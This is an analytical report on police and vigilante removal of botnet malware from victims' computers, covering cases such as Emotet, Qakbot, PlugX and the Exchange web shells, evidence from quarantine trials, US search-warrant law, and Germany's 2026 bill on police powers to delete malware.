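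Bontchev's solution was for owners to invite the program in advance. The program and the machine would each prove their identity with digital signatures, and the program would not install itself without an invitation. Most botnet victims can't invite it because they don't know they are infected. A court can authorize the police in the owner's place, but it can't tell them whether a particular computer is running a ventilator.

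### Repair by vigilantes: Wifatch and BrickerBot

Linux.Wifatch shows how a repair can become an access channel. Symantec (2015) estimated that Wifatch had infected tens of thousands of home routers and other connected devices, mostly by logging in with weak passwords through Telnet, an old remote-login service. Wifatch shut Telnet down, left a message telling owners to change their passwords and update their firmware, and tried to remove other malware. On one make of video recorder, it could schedule a weekly reboot, perhaps because it had no better way to protect the device.

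Symantec saw no malicious use of Wifatch in several months of monitoring, but Wifatch kept its own backdoors on the devices. These accepted only signed commands, though Wifatch's author admitted that somebody could steal the key or, more likely, that a bug could let anyone in. Police operations carry a similar risk, but unlike Wifatch, they have an end date set by a warrant.

BrickerBot went much further, using passwords built into devices to disable them permanently, US officials warned in ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017). Its author, who used the name Janit0r, told a reporter that the program tried to secure a device first and that destroying it was a "plan B", according to Silicon UK. By Janit0r's own count, BrickerBot had disabled more than two million devices by late April 2017, and F5's *BrickerBot* reports that Janit0r later claimed 10 million.

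BrickerBot may have been involved when customers of Sierra Tel, a California telecommunications company, lost their internet connections on 10 April 2017. Loeb (2017) says the outage, which affected customers with the same model of modem, may have resulted from two rival botnet families attacking the modems. Some customers waited until 22 April for a replacement. Destroyed modems can't take part in attacks, so the outage would have reduced the number of active bots and looked like progress by that measure.

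### What a successful test can prove

The FBI tested its commands before the Exchange and Masquerade operations and found no harm. How reassuring that result is depends on how many tests the FBI ran and how varied they were.

If defenders test a command on *n* machines with independent outcomes and none breaks, they can say with 95% confidence that the command's true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a command that breaks each machine with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of breaking none of them, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 100 successful tests rule out a failure rate above roughly 3%, and 3,000 rule out one above roughly 0.1%.

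These figures are illustrative, not estimates for a real operation. Defenders would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the command failed at that rate and they sent it to a million machines, it would break about 100 of them. Nobody could know in advance whether those would be old laptops or hospital computers.

The calculation also assumes that the tested machines resemble the real ones. Running a command 30,000 times on one laboratory server would probably reveal less than running it on a hundred machines with different versions of Windows, antivirus programs and faults. Reading the code also helps, because an engineer who knows that a command deletes one named file can rule out many failures without statistics.

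Defenders can limit the remaining risk by starting small. They might clean 100 machines, wait a few days, and then move on to 1,000. This helps only if they find out when something breaks. The PlugX portal made a gradual start possible because each country could choose individual networks.

The Navy's experience with Welchia also shows the danger of waiting, because its careful testing left the network exposed for a month. The longer defenders test a removal, the more time attackers have to steal from victims or install ransomware, so the right amount of testing depends on how much harm the malware is doing in the meantime.

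### Why "no damage reported" is weak evidence

Public accounts of the court-authorised removals, including the Exchange, Snake, PlugX and router operations, mention no machine that a removal broke. This is evidence against widespread failure. If a command had disabled hundreds of company email servers in April 2021, the administrators would have noticed, compared notes and complained, much as they did during Welchia.

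We can learn far less about rare failures from a lack of complaints. An owner who didn't know that a computer had PlugX wouldn't have connected a crash in September with a removal by the FBI. Many notices went through internet providers and arrived later, if at all. By then the owner might have reinstalled Windows or bought a new computer.

Defenders may not be able to see the damage either, because a computer that no longer starts stops contacting the server, just as one that has deleted PlugX does. If none of the roughly 4,258 American removals had failed, and the FBI would have heard of any failure, the failure rate would be below roughly 1 in 1,400. But the FBI had no way of hearing about every failure, so the operation doesn't establish even that limit. For Snake's eight computers, having no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 31%.

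The Emotet file's failed move is one mistake that certainly occurred. Outside researchers found it by reading the code. Owners did not complain because the mistake was harmless, but the case also shows how little agencies can learn by waiting for victims to report problems.

Agencies could learn more by asking a random sample of owners, some weeks after a removal, whether anything had stopped working. For routers and servers, they could also check whether each device still responded normally.

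### Emotet and Qakbot came back

Even if a removal succeeds on every machine it reaches, the criminals can still infect new victims, and they may get back into the cleaned machines through other malware.

Emotet returned less than seven months after the removal. On 15 November 2021, Duncan (*Emotet Returns*, 2021) found new emails from the botnet with infected Word and Excel files attached. TrickBot had helped to restart it. Cisco Talos, a security research group, first noticed the revival when TrickBot's servers began ordering infected computers to download and run a new version of Emotet. Researchers who had tracked the old botnet told The Record (*Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021) that the gangs had worked together in this way before and that the researchers had known Emotet could return through TrickBot.

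Computers that still had TrickBot after the police removal could have received the new version directly from TrickBot, without their owners opening another email. Nobody has published how many did, and some of TrickBot's victims had never had Emotet.

The new botnet was smaller than the old one. Black Lotus Labs counted about 130,000 different bots in the first four months or so (*Emotet Redux*, 2022), compared with more than 1.6 million infected devices before the takedown. The operators rebuilt their control servers in November, but the number of bots didn't rise much until mid-January. In 2019 Black Lotus Labs had seen an average of 40,000 bots a day. In March 2022 the count fell to 2,855 and then recovered to 6,435.

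The operators also changed how Emotet encrypted its traffic and checked its messages, so police probably couldn't have reused their 2021 file. By July 2023 the botnet had gone quiet again, according to WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023). The 2021 operation therefore stopped Emotet for several months, and the botnet was much reduced for a period after that. It is impossible to tell from the counts how much of that reduction was due to the removal and how much to the seized servers and the arrest or flight of the operators.

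Cisco Talos found that people linked to Qakbot continued a phishing campaign after the FBI's takedown. The campaign had begun in early August 2023, before the takedown, and distributed ransomware instead of Qakbot. Cisco Talos concluded that the FBI had not affected the systems they used to send phishing emails.

Qakbot reappeared on 11 December 2023, just over three months after the removal. The Hacker News' *QakBot Malware* (2023) describes a small campaign that Microsoft discovered against the hospitality industry. Someone posing as a US tax authority employee emailed victims a PDF that linked to a digitally signed installer. These were new infections, so they don't show that the FBI's uninstaller had failed. But Spamhaus, a group that tracks spam and malware, calls the 2023 dismantling temporary, and police later targeted Qakbot again in Operation Endgame, an international campaign against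 malware.

Other criminals can also take over the business. Recorded Future (2026) reports that newer loaders such as Latrodectus and CastleLoader expanded after Operation Endgame's takedowns in 2024. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* counted 21,425 botnet control servers in the second half of 2025, 24% more than in the first half. These are servers, not infected computers, but the increase gives no sign that removals have shrunk the business overall.

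When police removed Qakbot from someone's computer in August 2023, that person was still better off, even if the malware infected a hotel in another country that December. But a government that justifies removals by the harm botnets do to third parties should count the months of reduced crime as well as the machines cleaned.

### How long a router or website stays clean

Restarting a router in the KV Botnet undid the FBI's settings, so the number of routers cleaned is higher than the number still protected a few weeks later.

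How long a repaired website stays clean depends mainly on its owner. In the SocGholish operation, police cleaned only about one site for every 100 whose logins had leaked. The criminals could have used the remaining logins to infect more sites, unless the owners changed their passwords in time.

Shadowserver describes another way for attackers to return after a website is cleaned, called domain shadowing. Criminals break into the account that manages the site's domain name and create extra addresses under it, which lead to their own servers. These addresses keep working even if the owner deletes every malicious file from the website and changes the WordPress password.

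The June 2026 figures are a baseline and can't show how long the repair lasted. To find out, someone would have to check the cleaned sites again after several months and record which were infected, which had new passwords, and which had gone offline.

### Removal compared with notices and quarantine

Internet providers can also get machines cleaned by cutting off infected customers until they deal with the problem. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial comparing this with ordinary emails for customers with Mirai, malware that infects cameras, video recorders, routers and storage devices.

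The researchers worked with a European provider that has several million customers. Shadowserver sent the provider a daily list of infected addresses. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined 40, emailed 40, and told the other 43 nothing for 14 days. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, including banks and antivirus companies. Any other page redirected them to a notice that explained the infection. They could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form saying what they had done about the infection.

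To find out which customers were clean after 14 days, Çetin and colleagues combined Shadowserver's reports with two other sources that detect devices scanning for new victims. They then watched for another 21 days and counted a customer as still infected if the device showed up again. They also followed customers in two of the provider's other networks, who received no notice.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
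|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine with a notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no measurable difference, but quarantine did. It produced about seven more clean customers out of 40 than no notice, although the groups were small. The emails may have failed because many customers didn't notice or read them. Of the 16 people interviewed from the email group, eight remembered receiving the message and six had read it. If police rely on a provider's email to tell owners about a removal, many owners will probably never see it.

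Many devices became clean without their owners being notified, partly because Mirai doesn't survive a reboot. Owners who unplugged a camera removed the malware without knowing it was there. Business devices probably stay on for longer, which would explain their lower cleanup rate. PC malware such as Emotet sets up persistence, so a reboot doesn't remove it.

Mirai also shows why deleting malware may achieve little by itself. A police command that only deleted Mirai would have left devices as open to reinfection as a reboot does. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory, rebooted them to remove Mirai and reconnected them to the internet. Six were reinfected, after average times of 2 to 47 minutes. The seventh refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password, which kept the malware out for the 48 hours of the test.

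In people's homes, however, reinfection was rare. The researchers followed an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers for five months, and only five were infected again. Many customers had disconnected a device, changed a password or reset something, which would have helped. But most devices in the group that received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks, which the researchers couldn't explain. The laboratory times are therefore a poor guide to how soon a cleaned device will be reinfected in a home.

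*Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) tested whether quarantine also gets owners to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. The experiment studied customers whose servers attackers could have misused to flood other people's networks with traffic. Among quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who received only an email and over half of those who heard nothing. Here too, many of the vulnerable servers appeared and disappeared without anyone intending to fix them.

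Quarantine also has side effects. In the earlier group of 97, 18 customers told the provider that they couldn't work because of it, and some were running small businesses on a home connection. About a third ran a virus scanner on their PC, which did nothing for an infected camera. About half of the quarantined customers phoned the help desk. Providers pay for these calls and risk losing customers, so they have little reason to offer quarantine widely.

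No trial has compared quarantine directly with removal through the attacker's channel, and the available figures don't allow a ranking because they measure different things. The police file for Emotet reached only about 4% of the apparently infected American computers in its first weeks, and the 92% figure for quarantine describes customers the provider had already identified and cut off. A removal command works without the owner's help and can reach machines in many countries, while quarantine leads some owners to close the hole that let the malware in.

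Police removal and quarantine by internet providers could complement each other if defenders get the order right. A provider finds infected customers through the malware's traffic, which stops once police delete the malware. Police who want owners to change passwords or look for other infections therefore need to give providers the infected machines' addresses before the removal, and a provider would have to agree to quarantine a customer whose machine no longer looks infected.

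## United States law: a search warrant used to delete

Police who remove malware without the owner's consent need permission from somewhere else. In the United States they have asked the courts for it, at first through civil lawsuits and more recently through search warrants. Search warrants are poorly suited to this because they exist mainly to let police find and take evidence, while the FBI is using them to delete files from the computers of people it doesn't suspect of anything.

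### Coreflood: permission to stop the malware, but not to delete it

In April 2011, the Justice Department used criminal warrants to seize the servers and domain names of the Coreflood botnet. To act on victims' computers, it sued 13 unnamed "John Doe" defendants for fraud and illegal interception of communications. The court ordered the defendants to stop running Coreflood on other people's computers. It directed the US Marshals Service, with help from the FBI, to enforce that order by setting up a substitute server that would send the malware on victims' computers a command to stop.

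The measure still had to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and normally requires a warrant based on probable cause. In the *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, Judge Vanessa Bryant found that "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement made a warrant impracticable. These included "community caretaking", police work that protects people instead of investigating them. She called the measure minimally intrusive and allowed the server to send the command only to computers that seemed to be in the United States. Officials could keep only each computer's IP address, port and time of contact.

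The ruling is weak support for anything more ambitious because no one argued the other side. The defendants never appeared, and the owners of the infected computers were not parties to the case.

The court also never had to decide whether it could authorise deletion. Department of Justice prosecutors wrote in the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) that they would uninstall Coreflood only for owners who agreed in writing, and that this consent made the court's permission unnecessary. Barry Greene, whose organisation ran the substitute server, told Krebs on Security that officials "didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit".

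Prosecutors tracked the botnet by counting how often its bots made contact each day. Between 13 and 22 April the count fell by nearly 90% in the United States, but it also fell by more than 75% abroad, where the server sent no stop commands. Much of the decline must therefore have had other causes. One was probably that Coreflood could no longer update itself, which let antivirus companies catch up. The stop command was more useful for giving victims time to respond. When a hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, its staff could investigate without first having to stop an ongoing data leak.

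### One judge instead of 94

Before December 2016, a federal judge could usually issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district, one of 94 in the country. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), which drafts procedural rules for federal criminal cases, acknowledged that this limit had given the government a strong incentive to use civil lawsuits against botnets.

The new Rule 41(b)(6)(B) lets one judge authorise remote access to computers in many districts. Investigators must be looking into a violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5), the federal crime of damaging computers without authorisation. The computers must be "protected computers" damaged in this way and located in five or more districts.

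The committee said the amendment only settled which court hears a warrant application, and it left constitutional questions to later cases. It changed the heading of that part of the rule from "Authority to Issue a Warrant" to "Venue for a Warrant Application". One member dissented, arguing that judges would decide important privacy questions after hearing only from the government. The majority replied that judges have long approved searches of homes in the same way.

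The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several privacy groups shared the dissenter's worry and opposed the change. Techdirt's *Senators Not Impressed By DOJ's Answers On Rule 41 Changes* reported that 11 senators and 12 House members had sent the Justice Department questions about it. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe introduced bills to block the amendment, but it took effect on 1 December 2016.

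The Department of Justice had openly described its plans to clean victims' computers in *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2016), which discussed operations that would disrupt a botnet and "restore full control over computers to their legal owners". The department also maintained that the amendment gave the FBI no new power to search or seize. If that is right, the power to delete malware must come from another source in the law, and defenders of the Exchange operation had to identify that source.

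The Justice Department continued to seek civil orders for a time. In April 2017, it asked for a restraining order and a substitute server, as well as a search warrant, to act against the Kelihos botnet.

### The argument in the Exchange affidavit

In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant under the new rule to delete web shells from hundreds of Exchange email servers. The supporting affidavit, which prosecutors released with the Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), makes an argument with six steps:

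1. The servers are protected computers, because they are connected to the internet and so affect interstate or foreign commerce.
2. The web shells damaged them. Under the law, a computer is damaged if something makes its data or software less trustworthy (a loss of "integrity") or less available.
3. The servers are in at least five districts. The agent named eight, based on domain registration records and the approximate locations of IP addresses.
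4. The web shells are evidence and instruments of a crime, so the FBI may seize them.
5. The FBI may copy each web shell and then delete it from the server.
6. The FBI may wait up to 30 days before notifying the owners.

Almost any computer on the internet counts as a protected computer, and a mass hacking campaign nearly always affects computers in at least five districts. These two conditions therefore do little to limit the FBI.

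Damage is a little harder to establish. A web shell leaves the email system running, so it probably did not make anything less available. But the law requires impairment of only availability or integrity, not both, and a server that accepts commands from unauthorized users has plausibly lost some of its integrity.

In *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*, Schwarz, a former Justice Department cybercrime prosecutor, applied this definition to the FBI. Schwarz pointed out that deleting a file from someone's server without permission is also damage, and would normally be a crime under the same law. The law exempts "lawfully authorized" police activity, but Schwarz noted that the exemption doesn't authorize anything by itself and that no court had interpreted it. Much therefore depended on the warrant being valid, though this doesn't show that the FBI broke the law.

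The fourth step is the strongest. Breaking Defense's *Revealed* quotes the grounds in the FBI's application, which included evidence of a crime, contraband, and property used to commit a crime. A web shell is at least evidence of a crime and property used to commit one. Schwarz agreed that the code was evidence, but saw that as a reason not to delete it.

### Does permission to seize include permission to delete?

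Rule 41(b)(6) allows officers to search storage media and to "seize or copy electronically stored information", but it doesn't mention deletion. The warrant does mention it. The affidavit lists deletion alongside seizing and copying, but its unredacted passages don't explain why the rule covers deletion.

In *No Server Left Behind* (2021), Iftimie, a former national security official at the Justice Department, argued that the FBI seized the malware by deleting it, much as police seize drugs or the contents of a safe deposit box. In this view, the power to seize always included the power to delete, and the 2016 amendment only made deletion practical on a large scale.

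Schwarz replied that Rule 41 is for gathering evidence, and that it was amended to help with investigations across several districts, not to clean victims' computers. That seems too narrow, because police also seize contraband and criminals' tools to keep people from using them. The rule's wording also gives Iftimie some support, since "seize or copy" suggests that seizing electronic information can involve more than copying it.

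Supreme Court precedent also supports treating destruction as a seizure. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the court defined a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. Federal agents had destroyed a trace of white powder while testing it for cocaine, and the court treated this as a reasonable seizure.

Iftimie's comparison works best for the Exchange servers because the FBI copied each web shell before deleting it. Afterwards the FBI had the file and the server didn't, which is roughly what happens when police confiscate an object.

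### Is it reasonable when the owner is the victim?

A seizure must also be reasonable. In 2016 the Justice Department defended searches of victims' computers by comparing them to searches of a crime scene. But police usually search a crime scene to find out who committed the crime. The FBI's main purpose on the Exchange servers was to remove something, and it collected almost no evidence.

Iftimie acknowledged that police don't normally enter a victim's home with a search warrant when they could knock on the door, and that the department's regulations discourage using warrants to get documents from uninvolved people who would probably hand them over. He still thought the operation was justified because many of the remaining victims were smaller businesses that the FBI probably couldn't reach quickly, the command deleted only the malicious files, and a judge had reviewed the plan.

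Just Security's *We’re From the Government, We’re Here to Help* compared the web shells to bombs that a criminal group has hidden on private property in several states. Police who knew about the bombs would go in and defuse them, especially if the owners couldn't find them. The comparison explains why an owner's ignorance matters, but it exaggerates the urgency, because police wouldn't leave a live bomb in place for the more than five weeks between Microsoft's announcement of the attacks and the FBI's warrant application.

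Amoroso and Milch took the opposite view in Just Security's *Hack-to-Patch by Law Enforcement Is a Dangerous Practice*. They made three main objections:

- **The FBI's activity looks like an attack.** It could set off an expensive emergency response, or confuse security software that learns to recognise intruders. This is a fair point about commands sent through a web shell. However, they assumed that the FBI had exploited a vulnerability to get in, and the affidavit describes it using the web shells' own passwords.
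- **A command could cause unexpected damage.** They cited the Welchia worm, a poor comparison for a command that didn't spread. They were also sceptical that internal tests and a briefing to one outside expert were enough, and that criticism is stronger.
- **The FBI could have told the owners and let them remove the web shells.** It had done this with victims of the Joanap botnet. The agent's answer was that most owners were unlikely to succeed, since a month of public warnings had left so many web shells in place. But a general warning is different from a message that gives the exact location of a file.

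The FBI could have tested the last point by first writing to the owners whose contact details were public. This might have achieved little, as emails did in the trial by Çetin and colleagues, although that trial mostly involved home users with a different kind of malware.

Judges have little evidence about the benefits either. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that police takedowns are an effective way to counter cybercrime "with caveats", but noted that there is no standard way to measure their effectiveness.

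### One warrant for hundreds of computers

The Fourth Amendment also requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*, the ACLU feared that the new rule would let police search many computers with one warrant, often without describing each computer or showing probable cause to search it.

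The Exchange warrant avoided most of this problem because its list of web addresses identified each server and file. Schwarz objected that it didn't identify the victims, but the Fourth Amendment requires a description of the place, not its owner's name.

*Government Hacking*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that police hacking is always a search under the Fourth Amendment. Its review of unsealed court filings found that the government had a "spotty compliance record" on procedural requirements for such searches.

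### Delaying the notice

Police normally give the owner a copy of the warrant when they carry out a search. Federal law allows a delay if, for example, immediate notice might lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously endanger an investigation. If police want to seize stored electronic information during the delay, the court must also find the seizure reasonably necessary. Police must give notice within 30 days of the search, unless the facts justify a longer period.

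The agent in the Exchange case argued that the attackers might change their web shells if they heard about the operation before the FBI had finished. Breaking Defense reported that the judge made the finding by ticking a box beside a printed sentence.

Amoroso and Milch called the agent's argument "disingenuous". In their reading, the agent described the danger of telling the general public and email users but gave no reason not to tell the servers' owners. The affidavit is less clear than that, because its phrase "individual victim users of web shell-compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers" could easily mean the organisations that ran the servers.

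They also argued that secrecy made little sense because everyone already knew about the Exchange attacks. But the attackers didn't know that the FBI was about to delete their web shells. Keeping that secret justified a delay of days, but it would not have justified waiting a month after the last web shell was gone.

For remote searches, the FBI has to make only "reasonable efforts" to reach the owner. Some owners may never find out.

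### What an owner can do afterwards

An owner who does find out has few ways to object. The Justice Department said in 2016 that courts could review these warrants after the search, for example if prosecutors later used the evidence. But the owner of a hacked server is unlikely to be on trial. Xu Zewei, whom Italy extradited in April 2026 over the Exchange attacks, might have a reason to challenge the warrant, though he would probably struggle to object to a search of other people's computers.

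An owner could sue the officials responsible, but they would probably claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Courts can dismiss a case on this ground without deciding whether the search was constitutional, as the Congressional Research Service explained. Courts could keep doing this indefinitely, because a right is hard to establish if they never rule on it.

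Another part of the rule, Rule 41(g), lets people ask for their property back. In *Richman v. United States*, a federal court described it as one remedy for someone whose electronic files the government had unlawfully taken and kept. That case did not involve malware. The remedy would be of little use to an owner who wants a ruling on the removal itself, because it returns property and few people want a web shell back.

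Public accounts of the removals, from Exchange in 2021 to Gootloader in November 2026, mention no court ruling on a challenge by an owner. The legal theory seems to rest on applications approved by judges who heard only from the government. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code* (2021) predicted that the Exchange operation would lead to more operations and more precedent. Many more operations have followed, but the approvals of their applications are not equivalent to contested rulings.

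### How later operations stretched the theory

Amoroso and Milch feared that the government's ambitions would grow, and in most respects they did, though some later operations were narrower in certain ways.

| Operation | What went further than Exchange | What was more limited |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | Changed firewall rules | Cleaned only the control devices |
| Snake, 2023 | Disabled malware without a stated plan to copy it first | Eight computers, each of which had tested positive |
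| Qakbot, 2023 | Planned to put FBI software on victims' computers and send an uninstaller through them | Copied none of the computers' contents |
| KV Botnet, announced 2024 | Changed router settings and asked for up to 60 days' delay in notice | Installed no software |
| Moobot, 2024 | Deleted stolen data and had routers collect new routing information | Left owners able to undo the firewall change |
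| PlugX, 2024–2025 | Did not list the computers in advance, and used nine warrants in a row | Sent only the malware's own self-delete command |
| Masquerade, 2026 | Changed settings on routers that contained no malware | Left owners able to undo the changes |

The PlugX operation fits the theory poorly in two ways. The FBI kept no copy of the malware, so the only "seizure" was its destruction. *Jacobsen* suggests that this can still count as a seizure. The description of the place to be searched is a bigger problem, because the FBI applied to clean any American computer that contacted a particular server. The malware's behaviour identified each machine as infected, but the judge couldn't review a list of the machines beforehand.

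The changes to firewall and router settings are harder to defend as seizures, because closing a port takes nothing away. The government could argue that the FBI closed the port to stop attackers from undoing a lawful seizure, which is plausible for a temporary setting that a restart removes. But in later applications, the government asked to make the kind of changes that the Exchange warrant had expressly ruled out.

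Too little is public about the Gootloader operation to tell whether it stretched the theory further.

Schwarz imagined the FBI stretching the use of search warrants much further, by hacking into private networks to delete every copy of a film that has angered Saudi Arabia. The existing theory wouldn't allow this, because the film isn't a tool for damaging computers and the computers that hold it aren't damaged. A more realistic problem would involve a legitimate remote-access program that hackers have also used. If the FBI deleted it from a thousand machines, some owners might lose a program they had installed themselves.

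Patching would be a smaller step than deleting films, but it doesn't fit the seizure theory either. The vulnerable software was part of the victim's system before the attack, and a patch adds or replaces code instead of removing the attacker's tool. The best argument for patching would be that the attackers would otherwise come straight back, which is also the argument for closing a port. A judge who accepted that argument for a firewall rule might accept it for a patch, even though a patch is harder to undo and more likely to break something.

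The Just Security article that defended the Exchange operation proposed questions for the government to ask before each new application, including how widespread the attack is, whether owners have had a chance to fix the problem, how precisely the FBI can identify each target, and whether outsiders have tested the method. The article also urged the government to publish its guidelines, while acknowledging that no law requires it to have any.

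David Brumley, a computer security professor at Carnegie Mellon University, supported removing the web shells but questioned whether the FBI was the right agency to do it, according to Dark Reading's *Debating Law Enforcement's Role in the Fight Against Cybercrime*. Schwarz wanted Congress to amend the computer crime law or pass a new one. A statute could specify when the government may delete malware, change a setting or install a patch, and what it owes an owner if the repair goes wrong.

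## Law outside the United States, across borders and for private companies

American judges have approved removals by treating them as a kind of seizure. In November 2026 Germany's parliament gave police a specific power to delete malware, after a dispute over whether they had been allowed to remove Emotet in 2021. Police in the Netherlands and Japan also have statutory powers to enter other people's computers. But a national law alone can't settle whether police may send a command to machines in another country, and security companies generally don't have these police powers.

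### Did German police exceed their powers against Emotet?

Critics argued that the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) had probably exceeded its powers in the Emotet operation, and that the operation's success was no reason to skip a legal review. The argument against the BKA depends on the German distinction between investigating crimes and averting dangers. Investigators may seize evidence and objects connected with a crime. Averting dangers is mainly the job of the police forces of Germany's 16 states, and in 2021 the BKA could do it only for certain tasks, such as countering international terrorism. Stopping Emotet on a victim's computer looks much more like averting a danger than gathering evidence.

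Bertram, the Frankfurt prosecutor, explained the justification in her 2022 talk. Prosecutors used a "hybrid" order that combined elements of seizure with the use of technical means. Because Emotet's servers kept changing, the order also covered systems that investigators had not yet found. Prosecutors added further seizure orders and relied on an ancillary power, under which permission for a measure includes the lesser steps needed to carry it out. For example, police who may search a flat may also open its locked door.

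This is a reasonable basis for redirecting Emotet's traffic, which is the problem Bertram said the order was meant to solve. She described the police servers as infrastructure for securing evidence. The basis is weaker for the removal on 25 April, because by then police had been collecting that evidence for three months without needing to remove anything. The best defence is that police were by then removing their own program from the victims' computers, but that doesn't explain what allowed them to install it there.

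The later legislation gives the critics some support. GdP (2026), a police union that welcomed the new powers, called the planned provision for the Federal Police the first explicit statutory basis for such measures. The German Informatics Society (GI) opposed the powers but also described them as the first of their kind. This doesn't prove that the 2021 operation was unlawful, since parliaments sometimes spell out a power that already exists.

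### The right to an intact computer

In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's own IT systems, which it derived from the general right of personality. The right covers systems, such as home laptops, that people use as their own and that can hold enough varied data to reveal important parts of their lives.

The court applied this right to police spyware on 24 June 2025, in BVerfG's *Teilweise Verfassungswidrigkeit der strafprozessualen Ermächtigungen zur Quellen-Telekommunikationsüberwachung und zur Online-Durchsuchung* (2025). The law had allowed investigators to install spyware on suspects' devices to record their communications. The court struck down this power for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less, because recording a device's entire data stream is a very serious intrusion. It also found a formal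 error in the law on secretly searching a whole computer, because parliament had not named the constitutional article on the secrecy of telecommunications, which the law restricts. The court left that law in force until parliament could replace it.

Part of the reasoning in the case matters for malware removal, although the case wasn't about that. Protection starts when someone accesses the system, before they have copied any data, because access alone puts the data at risk. A police command could therefore interfere with the right even if it only deleted malware and sent nothing back. Police could reply that the malware had already destroyed the computer's integrity and that they were restoring it. That is a good reason to consider the interference justified, but it doesn't mean the owner consented to the access.

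Second, the state needs a stronger reason the deeper it intrudes. A command that deletes one program reveals far less than spyware does, so the limits the court set for surveillance don't automatically apply to removals.

### What the German bill allows

Germany's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, a federal government bill of June 2026, would give the BKA and the Federal Police three main powers to avert cyberattacks. They could ban the operation of a dangerous system, block or redirect its traffic, and read, delete or change data on it without the owner's knowledge. According to the bill's notes on the Federal Police, the last power is meant for use on victims' systems as well as attackers'.

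The bill attaches several conditions to the power to read, delete or change data:

- The danger must come from the system that police enter.
- Police may touch only malware and other attack tools, technical traces of the attack, and data that the attack targeted, such as stolen files.
- They must take technical precautions, where possible, to keep within those limits.
- When they finish, they must undo their changes if they can, unless that would defeat the purpose.
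- They must protect their own tools against misuse by others.

Stricter rules apply if police enter a private system without consent in a way that lets them collect data. There must be an urgent danger to something important, such as the security of the state, someone's life, or many people's computers. Police also need a court order. If there is no time to get one, a senior official can approve the measure, but the approval lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.

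It is unclear whether police would need a court order to send a command that only deletes malware from a home computer. The stricter rules wouldn't apply if the command doesn't make data collection possible, but the Constitutional Court regards access itself as the start of the danger. The safer reading is that any entry into a private computer makes collection possible.

The stricter rules could also be hard to apply to a botnet, because an application must identify the connection or device that police want to enter. The FBI had no list of these connections or devices for PlugX. German police could first use a sinkhole to collect addresses and then apply to a court, but some of the addresses would be out of date by the time the court decided.

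The table applies the bill's wording to types of repair that the FBI has carried out, and to patching.

| Repair | Does the bill seem to allow it? |
|---|---|
| Deleting a web shell from a company's email server | Yes, and without a court order |
| Sending a self-delete command to a home computer | Yes, if the computer is a source of danger, probably with a court order |
| Removing an attacker's DNS servers from a router's settings | Probably, because the settings are traces of the attack |
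| Closing a management port that attackers used | Doubtful, because the owner's own setting isn't part of the attack |
| Installing the manufacturer's patch | Probably not |

The BKA's general power to take "necessary measures" probably does not cover the last two, though police might argue that it does. That power applies only where the law has no special rule, and the bill has one for changing data on computers.

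The bill adds the owners of affected systems to the people police must notify, so an owner should eventually find out about an intrusion. Police may also forbid the system's operator to tell those affected for as long as disclosure would interfere with averting the danger or prosecuting a crime. They need a court's consent to keep such a ban in place for longer than 12 months.

### Criticism of the bill, and where it stands

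The most specific criticism came from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. In July 2026 it asked that the BKA be required to get a court order every time it enters a system, including a company's. It argued that people often use the same computer for private and business purposes, and that police may not be able to tell whether they have entered a private or a business system until afterwards. It added that secret intrusions affect companies' fundamental rights too.

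The Bundesregierung (2026) rejected the proposal in its reply, arguing that the distinction between private and other systems follows from the right to the integrity of IT systems, and cited the decisions of June 2025. This explains why private systems need special protection, but it doesn't resolve the practical objection that police who see only an internet address can't know what a computer holds. A self-employed accountant's laptop, for example, may hold family photographs as well as clients' tax records. An extra court order would take some time, but the bill's three-day rule for emergencies already allows for that.

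GI supported the bill's defensive measures for Germany's cybersecurity agency, but rejected the police powers to intervene in computers on technical and constitutional grounds. In its lobbying entry, *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Cyber-Sicherheit* (2026), AG KRITIS, a group of experts on critical infrastructure, called on parliament to delete the "hackback" powers entirely. KBV, which represents doctors in the public health system, wanted better protection for people who have a legal right to refuse to testify. For example, police looking for malware on a doctor's infected computer could come across patient records.

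The government narrowed its first draft. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, acknowledged that the June version limited police to data connected with the danger and defined private systems more clearly, but said these changes addressed only some of the objections. The think tank interface pointed out that the government was planning similar powers for Germany's foreign intelligence service.

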